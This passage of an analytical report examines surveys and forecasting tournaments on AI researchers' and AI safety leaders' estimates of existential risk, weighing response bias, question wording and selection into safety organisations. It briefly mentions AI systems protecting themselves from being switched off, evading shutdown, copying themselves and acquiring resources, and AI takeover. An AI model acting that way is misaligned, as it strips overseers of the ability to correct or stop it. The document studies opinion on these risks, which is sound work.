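Another table in the paper's appendix appears to show a much larger effect. In it, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. These figures can't be right as printed. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, but the paper gives the median for those who had thought a lot as 5%. The percentages also imply that about 1,000 people in the two groups answered above 10%. Only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents answered 10% or more, which would leave almost nobody from the group that had thought a moderate amount. The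 anonymised answers are public, so someone could recalculate the table. Until then, the 71% should not be used as evidence that reflection leads to alarm.

### Who answered

About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but the response rate was only 15%. By Manski's method for missing answers, the share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 9% to 94%.

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who responded to their survey and 589 who didn't. Industry researchers were 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia 84% as likely. These differences should not shift the median much, because the groups were small or gave similar estimates to everyone else. If anything, more replies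 from Asia would have raised the extinction figure. But the comparison covers only careers and demographics. The nonrespondents' views on AI risk, the characteristic most likely to bias the results, are unknown.

The true median would be below 5% if researchers who put the risk at 5% or more were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, because their true share would then be just under half. A ratio of 1.4 is quite ordinary, and the difference between academia and industry was larger. The 5% figure is therefore unreliable, and a true median of 2% or 3% would not be very surprising.

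The broader finding is much more robust. If the true share giving at least 10% were 5% rather than the 38% observed, worried researchers would have to have been about twelve times as likely as others to respond. That is hard to believe, because the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

AI Impacts offers more evidence that the result didn't come from people already committed to worrying about AI. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and the median probability of extinction was the same among people who had barely thought about those impacts as in the whole sample. In 2022 the organisers also sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and saw no systematic difference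 in response rates. They changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, so this was not a careful experiment.

Some researchers decline to take the surveys because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to answer because too many took what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges that she knows of a few such cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10% of non-respondents. The share giving at least 5% would drop from 58% to 53%, and the median would not change, if that figure is correct, if all of these people would answer zero, and if the other non-respondents resemble the respondents.

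Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior researchers would be over-represented because they have fewer emails to answer, and they were. But seniority has little effect on the answers. Among respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Long experience may matter slightly more, since the share was 48% among people with 20 years or more in their field. Mitchell's other complaint, that AI Impacts didn't invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences, is harder to answer, because many researchers there study the harms of present-day systems and may well have less patience with talk of extinction.

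If the critics are right that worried researchers were more likely to respond, the surveys underestimate the gap in concern between the networks and the rest of the field. That would weaken the claim that concern is widespread and leave a larger gap for selection or influence to explain.

### Objections to the questions

Dietterich also objected to the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Not every researcher accepts this, and one who thinks it unlikely could assign a 5% chance to disaster if it arrives but see hardly any danger overall. This is a good objection to the question about long-run outcomes. It applies less to the three extinction questions, which don't include the assumption and whose median answers were at least as high. But those questions came at the end of the survey, and earlier ones may have influenced the answers.

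Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism. Yet the one version that did specify a mechanism, loss of control, produced the highest estimates, so more detail would not necessarily have lowered them.

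Open Philanthropy funded the research together with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports work on AI risk. AI Impacts replies that it has little trouble finding funds for such work, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents in order to reduce bias. Grace says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of manipulating the results. The funding probably matters more in the choice of questions, since a team with other interests might have asked the same researchers something quite different.

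### Prompted and open questions

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand and concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (2025) that researchers are mostly not worried about an existential threat. Only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. The share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry, as in the AI Impacts survey.

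The 3.4% excludes answers about "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), which Karanam counted separately. The four categories together make up about 10% of answers. The response rate was also low. AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, puts it at 4% and notes that the team excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

Even so, a better response rate would probably not make the two surveys agree, because they measure different things. A question about the greatest worry allows only one answer, so a researcher who is certain that AI will spread misinformation, and thinks there is a 5% chance it will end humanity, may well write "misinformation" and not mention the risk to humanity. The answer also depends on what comes to mind first, which for most people will be something they have seen happen.

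A prompted question has the opposite effect, because it introduces the idea of extinction and asks for a number from people who may never have considered one. Zero can seem too confident an answer, so some respondents may write 5% to mean "unlikely". In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost six orders of magnitude lower when they saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

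AI Impacts doubts that anything similar happened in its own survey. It argues that someone whose real guess was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1% and would be unlikely to answer 5%, and that rounding can't explain the many answers of 10% or more. Both points are fair if respondents had a real guess to round, but someone who made up a number on the spot might have given a different one in response to a different prompt.

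AI Impacts' less famous questions narrow the gap between the two surveys. Respondents rated how much concern 11 possible scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. More than half of respondents thought people's worries about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

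They also read a short version of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. About 54% thought this problem was very important or among the most important in the field, but only 31% thought working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. The typical researcher in both surveys accepts that a catastrophe is possible but works on other things.

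This makes the AI risk estimate an incomplete measure of what sets the networks apart. Two researchers can both estimate the risk at 5%, but only one may change careers because of it. That researcher is far more likely to end up in an AI safety office. Selection may therefore depend on how people react to their estimates as well as on the estimates themselves, and a survey that records only the estimates won't detect differences in reaction.

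Wording affects other surveys too. Grace and colleagues summarise three of them:

- In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from two of the same conferences, and 524 of the 2,652 they contacted took part. The median for an extremely bad long-run outcome was 2%.
- In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, from a target population of 6,323, 36% agreed.
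- In 2023, the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors about where "we will land with AI in the end". Some 72% were optimistic and 17% pessimistic.

The 2019 figure was 2%, so researchers' estimates have not always been 5%. The 36% result is compatible with a wide range of probabilities, because a person who puts the risk at 5% might or might not call it plausible. Optimism does not imply a low risk estimate. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and almost half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

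### Familiarity with safety arguments

People inside the networks often suspect that researchers are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by emailing 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who replied, about 10%, rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, then said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and its risks.

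Many respondents were unfamiliar with AI safety ideas. "Instrumental convergence", which is central to the case for worrying about AI, is the claim that intelligent systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as protecting themselves from being switched off. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better.

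Participants who were more familiar with AI safety tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some scepticism may come more from not having read the literature than from rejecting it. Unfamiliarity with the jargon hadn't stopped most participants from taking the subject seriously, as 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

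The correlation behind this inference is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The sample also mixes safety researchers with other researchers. The safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and Field recruited most of them through a Cambridge AI safety fellowship that also funded the study. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 for the statement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry researchers.

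Safety researchers know their field's vocabulary and are worried about AI risk, which is probably why they chose the field. If nearly all of them know instrumental convergence well, including them could produce a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else. A fairer test would be to exclude them and check whether professors who know the arguments are more worried than professors who don't.

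Even a strong correlation in that group could arise because uneasy people seek out the arguments, or because of a hidden trait of the kind Shalizi and Thomas describe. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar than the others with standard machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could reverse the argument and attribute their worry to ignorance of how the systems work.

In Field's one randomised test, each participant read one of four passages: Russell's short explanation of the danger, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or, as a control, a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario had no clearer effect than the magazine article.

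Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading for a few minutes is also a poor substitute for absorbing these ideas over years in the field. Still, if unfamiliarity were the main reason for researchers' scepticism, one might have expected Russell's explanation to have a larger effect.

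## Surveys inside AI safety organisations

Fifty-nine AI safety leaders answered the February 2026 survey at the Summit on Existential Security. Their median answer was 25% and their mean was 34%. Their lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median among machine learning researchers.

The absence of estimates below 5% among the 59 leaders fits selection better than influence. By AI Impacts' figures, about two in five machine learning researchers put the risk below 5%. If the leaders had started with the same spread of views, around two dozen of them would have been below 5%, and influence would have had to raise every one of those estimates to 5% or more. Influence is seldom that thorough. For example, most American students with a politically different roommate kept their views. An invitation list easily produces this result, because someone who puts the risk at 1% rarely ends up running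 an organisation devoted to it, and most of those who did would leave.

### Who attended the summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism holds the invitation-only summit for leaders in the field. According to *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, a committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests for an earlier edition, and the organisers asked about 25 people to recommend lesser-known members of their networks. Such recommendations bring in more people, but mostly friends of friends. The published 2026 results also cover only the attendees who agreed to share their answers.

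The critic who placed the attendees in an "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" cluster guessed that the cluster accounts for roughly 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic objected to influence as well as selection, saying that the organisers invite people partly for their outlook, give them memos by the cluster's most central figures, poll them, and then present the results as the beliefs of the field's leaders.

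One of the organisers agreed that the point about selection was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the critic overstated the memos' influence. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, many attendees had thought about the questions long before, and many had probably answered before reading much, though the organiser did not have full data on this. The disputed memos argued for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, so any influence should appear mainly in the answers about priorities, where 73% wanted more resources for that problem. The invitation list is a more serious concern for the 25% figure.

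The list could have biased the result in either direction. Another commenter named five groups outside the cluster: people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, researchers who treat safety as a social problem, and people around Anthropic. One attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. More academics would probably have lowered the median, and more pause campaigners would probably have raised it.

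Nine of the 59 respondents put the risk at 70% or more. Some of the disagreement is about what words mean. One respondent thought extinction less than 10% likely but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Respondents who expected human-level AI sooner tended to be more worried, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected timing account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

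### The 2020 and 2021 surveys

Two older surveys went to researchers at a list of institutions instead of the guests at an event. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, including through war or deliberate misuse. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did too little technical safety research ("neglected research" below) or because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended ("misaligned AI").

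| | August 2020 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 75 of 135 (56%) | 44 of about 117 (38%) |
| Median | 10% | 20% neglected research, 30% misaligned AI |
| Mean | 23% | 30% neglected research, 40% misaligned AI |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |

The misaligned-AI question should have produced the lower figure, because it leaves out most misuse and war. Its median was three times as high.

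The wording of the outcome may be part of the reason. "Existential catastrophe" sounds like extinction, and some people probably read it that way despite the definition supplied. "Drastically less than it could have been" sounds milder and could cover a future much better than the present but far short of what was possible. One respondent reported compromising between that reading and outright destruction. Bensinger later said that losing 10% of the future's potential would count, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe requires the loss of most of it.

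The surveys also used different answer formats. Bensinger asked respondents to fill in a number, while the 2020 respondents chose from a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a list makes low answers look normal.

The two surveys also went to somewhat different groups. Only four institutions received both: MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy. Bensinger also surveyed people at OpenAI and DeepMind, and people who had recently left OpenAI. The 2020 team instead added independent researchers and eight other organisations, including the Canadian research institute Mila and the Partnership on AI.

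MIRI's larger share of the replies, the most popular explanation for the rise since 2020, accounts for only part of it. Removing the five people who named MIRI lowers the mean for misaligned AI from 40% to 35% and leaves the median at 30%. Others from MIRI may have left their employer blank, but also removing all six undeclared respondents who answered 60% or more would lower the median only to 21%, double the 2020 figure.

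Bensinger's part in a public debate could have affected the answers. The survey grew out of that debate, on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Bensinger had criticised an analysis for giving low probabilities to some AI risks. Bensinger had also quoted a prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the neglected-research risk above 10%. Respondents who followed the debate may have anchored on that prediction or wanted to agree with the person asking. Any such effect was limited, since only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents, and 6 of the 14 outside MIRI, answered above 10%.

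The description of the outcome and the answer format seem the most likely causes, since they affected every respondent, but nobody has rerun the survey with only those features changed. When the 2020 team asked about the next 50 years alone, the median fell to 5%. The summit's 25% for the period to 2100 is much higher. Safety researchers' estimates may well have risen as AI systems improved, but the two surveys are too different to measure any rise.

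The comments on these surveys also contain some evidence about social pressure, not all of which points towards higher risk estimates. One person who had answered 65% in 2020 recalled feeling odd about it, because they expected reputable effective altruists to say 10% and worried about making the community look weird. Another member tried to predict Bensinger's results before they came out and guessed a median of 6% for neglected research, but the actual median was 20%. It is hard to conform to a consensus without knowing roughly what it is, though people presumably have a better idea of what their own officemates think.

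### Differences between organisations

Bensinger published the anonymised answers, including employers where respondents had named them. The medians of those answers follow, with means in brackets, excluding one respondent who gave ranges.

| Employer | Respondents | Neglected research | Misaligned AI | Range for misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% (70%) | 70% (80%) | 66–98% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% (39%) | 39% (39%) | 15–63% |
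| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% (16%) | 42.5% (35%) | 6–50% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% (13%) | 26% (21%) | 2–30% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 10% (19%) | 15% (27%) | 10–56% |
| Not stated | 16 | 20% (33%) | 35% (45%) | 3–95% |

All five respondents at MIRI gave higher answers on misaligned AI than anyone at the other four institutions. With 27 respondents in total, this would happen by chance about once in 80,000 tries if employer and opinion were unrelated. The type of work does not explain the gap, since technical safety researchers at the other institutions averaged 29% and strategy and governance researchers averaged 28%.

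The pattern mostly disappears without MIRI. Employer accounts for 61% of the variation among all 27 answers, but only 11% among the 22 from outside MIRI. Assigning those 22 people to the four institutions at random would produce about 14% on average. With samples this small, a real difference of 10 or 15 points between, say, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy could easily go undetected. Still, there is no sign in the answers that sharing an employer generally pulls people towards a common estimate, and estimates at the Oxford institute ranged from 10% to 56%.

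The networks' estimates were high even outside MIRI. The 22 people at the other institutions gave a median estimate of 26% for the risk from misaligned AI, several times what machine learning researchers gave for catastrophe in the 2019 and 2022 surveys, although the questions differed.

### Hiring by view or local influence

Shared exposure is a poor explanation for MIRI's position. In 2021, OpenAI's staff worked with some of the most advanced language models but were much less worried than MIRI's staff, and both groups could read the same papers and forums. The remaining explanations are that MIRI hired people who already shared its view, that colleagues influenced one another, or both.

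An organisation can select staff by their views without testing those views at interview. MIRI's founder had been warning about AI since the early 2000s, and a job there appeals most to people who think disaster is likely unless somebody does something unusual. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% can find plenty of work at OpenAI or Oxford. Applicants therefore sort themselves before managers choose anyone, and managers have a legitimate reason to prefer people who think the institute's research plans are worth pursuing.

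Hiring alone can explain the gap only if there were enough very worried people outside MIRI to recruit. All 22 people at the other named institutions put the risk from misaligned AI below 66%, but five of the 16 who left their employer blank put it at 70% or more. The published answers don't show where those five worked. If they worked elsewhere, MIRI could have recruited its very worried staff without changing anyone's mind. If they worked at MIRI, such views were very rare outside it, and MIRI had either hired nearly everyone who held them or helped to produce them.

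Local influence is also plausible. A small staff that spends years discussing one problem, under a founder with a settled and forceful view of it, could easily converge. The same should be true to some degree of other small research groups, but the Oxford institute, whose founder wrote the most famous book on the subject, shows no such convergence. So if influence did operate at MIRI, it probably depended on something particular to the place, or on recruits who already leaned that way. As with the French students, influence may work best between people who already half agree, and hiring by view would bring such people together.

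Sorting between organisations also does not change the networks' overall average. If MIRI hires the most worried researcher from Oxford, MIRI's average may rise and Oxford's will fall, but the networks still contain the same people with the same opinions. Even conclusive proof that MIRI hires by view would therefore not explain why the networks as a whole are more worried than outsiders.

In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* since their first year in AI safety or governance. In that scenario, a single hostile system rapidly becomes able to take over the world. This result counts against the view that members simply absorb the founding texts, but the evidence is limited because it relies on respondents' memory and leaves out people who had quit.

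It also doesn't show that members became less worried overall. Asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, respondents gave median probabilities of 10% to 12.5% for each of five well-known scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios", most of which nobody had written up. They rated their confidence in these answers at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. A friendly interpretation is that they thought for themselves and found several independent routes to disaster. A sceptic would say that when the original argument weakened, they kept the conclusion and found new reasons for it. The published results don't include their total risk estimates before and after the change, which would help to decide between these interpretations because a weaker argument should lower the total unless new evidence replaces it.

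### Staff at AI companies since 2025

No AI company appears to have published a survey of its employees' risk estimates in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and universities in August and September 2025. The interviews, about the prospect of AI taking over AI research, revealed a divide between company researchers and academics. AI Impacts' broad "industry" category could hide a similar divide over extinction risk at the leading companies, but 25 interviews are too few to measure one.

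Petitions reach far more people than surveys inside AI safety organisations but provide less information about their views. In July 2026 more than 1,200 AI company employees signed a statement, reported by Fortune (2026), asking the US government to support work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories were self-selected, and a person could support the request while putting the risk of extinction at 1%.

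A few AI company employees have given numerical estimates of the risk. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. These estimates are high given that they exclude disempowerment that people survive. But both men work on safety, and Hubinger commented on a draft of Bensinger's questions in 2021. Because they belong to the safety networks as well as to the companies, we can infer little from their views about what engineers elsewhere in the companies think.

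Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic that month. TechSpot quoted Coxon as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand them but feel locked in a race. If he is right, access to advanced models isn't enough to produce a common view, even among direct competitors. This is one person's impression, though, and surveys of current staff miss people who have left, as Coxon did. Those who leave a safety organisation tend to be the unworried, while a company that builds AI can lose its worried staff. Bensinger included people who had recently left OpenAI in his 2021 survey, but the published answers don't identify them, so nobody can check whether they were more worried than the colleagues who stayed.

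Coxon also said that senior employees were more concerned than junior ones, a pattern that AI Impacts did not find among machine learning researchers in general. Senior staff may see more of what unreleased models can do, they may have spent longer among worried colleagues, or Anthropic and OpenAI may have promoted people who took the danger seriously from the start.

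## Comparisons of AI experts with forecasters

Survey respondents answer separately, so none of them has to defend an answer to someone who disagrees. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought worried and unworried people together and paid them to argue about AI risk for weeks or months. If members of the networks are worried mainly because they have heard good arguments, capable outsiders who hear out the same arguments should become worried too.

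### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. They forecast alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. In the fourth and final stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts.

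The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2100 for accurate predictions, so they rewarded other things. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the scheme to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. For short-run questions, the organisers offered bonuses for accuracy, payable in 2024 and 2030. On long-run questions, participants gave their own estimates and earned money by predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. The organisers also gave cash to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

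Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives median estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from AI. "Catastrophe" means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes a fall in population below 5,000.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
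| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The 15 experts on existential risk in general were more worried than the AI experts, giving a median probability of 4.75% for extinction from AI by 2100.

All these figures are low by the networks' standards. The AI experts gave 3%, which is much closer to the 5% that machine learning researchers gave for extinction or a similarly bad outcome than to the 25% at the 2026 summit of safety leaders. The tournament is therefore better evidence of why superforecasters differ from moderately worried experts than of why the most worried people are so worried.

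### How the organisers found their experts

The organisers wrote to university departments, company laboratories and groups working on existential risk, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and asked their professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and analysts chose participants based on their publications and work history. Karger calls the result a convenience sample and accepts that it raises the question "who were your experts?"

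About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11%. The two groups therefore differed in their ties to effective altruism and existential risk networks as well as in their expertise.

The higher median among the general existential risk experts is some evidence that those ties went with higher estimates, because their specialty largely grew up inside the networks, but 15 people are too few to settle it. The AI experts' median doesn't settle it either. If the 42% applied to them too, about 13 of the 32 had attended a meetup. If those 13 gave the 13 highest answers, only three or four of the other 19 would need to have answered around 3% or more to produce the reported median, and the rest could have agreed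 with the superforecasters. But the median is also consistent with attendance making no difference. Deciding between these possibilities requires comparing attendees with non-attendees in the same field.

Selection also affected the superforecasters. Three of them told Karger that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, and would rather do crossword puzzles or read. This is the "bouncing off" that Sempere's fellow forecaster complained about. The superforecasters who did take part were therefore probably more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger suspects that the most worried experts also stayed away, because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. If so, both absences made the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

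Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A general sense that the world is fragile would produce this pattern, and it may well be the kind of unrecorded trait that Shalizi and Thomas warn about. Someone with this sense is likely both to be attracted to a movement concerned with global catastrophes and to worry about AI, whether or not anyone in the movement discusses AI. Karger offers another explanation, that people expect AI to make pandemics and nuclear war more likely, so one belief about AI raises all three estimates.

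### How far the tournament moved anyone

Between the private first stage and the end, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the medians more than halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but their ratio fell only from 12 to 8. Karger puts little weight on the change because news during those months may have caused it.

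Dropouts make the result harder to interpret. Around half the experts left before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The final median covers 29 of the 32 AI experts, so it probably includes the last forecasts of some who had left early and missed much of the debate. The experts' median might have moved further if they had stayed.

The quality of the arguments also varied. Karger remembers an expert who based a forecast on a book by Toby Ord and a superforecaster who replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion. Some exchanges were excellent, and others sounded like two ten-year-olds arguing. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted afterwards that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was hype, so he was unprepared to argue with them.

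Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the failure to converge puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing views. The risk of embarrassment encourages care in forecasts about next year, but forecasters don't face that risk with forecasts about 2100. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme answers only to long-range questions. They also overestimated how worried the other participants would be. Years among worried colleagues could explain this, but so could the general tendency to assume that others share one's views.

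### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested a simpler reason for the stalemate. Many participants were new to the case for AI risk, and even a smart person might not absorb it in a couple of months of discussion while also answering a dozen other questions.

In April and May 2023, before that post appeared in July, the institute ran a smaller and more intensive project that helps to test the idea. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*) recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and argued their case well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others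 in effective altruism recommended the 11 concerned participants.

The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them put questions to specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

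The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which AI rules over a large human population would not count.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
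| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how the public and governments had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, so the sceptics persuaded at most the other three. One of those three had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had come to think an AI takeover was more likely to leave survivors, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

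Ignorance of the other side's case probably does not explain the stalemate, since each group gave a recognisable account of the other's best arguments in a survey at the end. However, as a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the project, the sceptics' account left out an important argument of the concerned group, that survival requires many things to go right, several of them unlikely. The sceptics themselves argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Anyone who accepts one of these framings expects the other side to prove every step, and the sceptics could apparently study the concerned position for 80 hours without adopting its framing.

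Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap:

- The participants had not engaged properly with one another. The hours and the summaries count against this.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030. This explained little.
- They expected different things in the long run. The evidence supported this.
- They disagreed about how the world works in general. The evidence supported this as well.

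The two groups' long-run forecasts were surprisingly similar. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad within the next thousand years. But the concerned group put most of that danger before 2100. Its median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

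The two groups based their dates on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals after a more intelligent species arrived.

The four explanations do not include selection, which the project could not have measured because the organisers had picked people for their disagreement. But selection fits easily with the fourth explanation. If people differ early in life in how far they trust a long chain of reasoning, and the networks reward that trust, the networks will fill with people who find the case for AI risk persuasive. The institute also noticed that the sceptics met deadlines more reliably, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience, although neither group was given a personality test.

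### Whose change of mind would count

Participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their estimates for 2100. A good crux needs both a large effect and a fair chance of going either way. If someone's estimate is 25%, and they see a 20% chance of an event that would lower it to 6%, their estimate must rise to about 30% if the event doesn't happen, so that the probability-weighted average remains 25%.

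That example is close to the concerned group's best crux. This was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Neel Nanda, would say by 2030 that their own AI risk estimates had halved. The sceptics would also learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Their best crux was whether, in 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. They thought this only 5% likely, and would raise their own estimates from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

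Neither group trusted the other side much. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the result would not affect their estimates at all. The concerned group would give superforecasters some weight, but considerably less than they would give alignment researchers.

Rosenberg and colleagues think a peer's change of mind would influence participants because they would take it as a sign of surprising new evidence, and that a wish to fit in is a less likely explanation. That seems right for people answering a questionnaire alone, though few would admit to conformity on one. Either way, the sceptics said as readily as the concerned group that they expected other people's opinions to move them. Such direct testimony about social influence is rare.

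Real-world evidence would do less to bring the sides together. The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Concerned participants thought this 25% likely and sceptics 1%. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5. Faster American economic growth, a common topic in public debate, would not have changed the median participant's view on either side.

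### Whether failed persuasion points to selection

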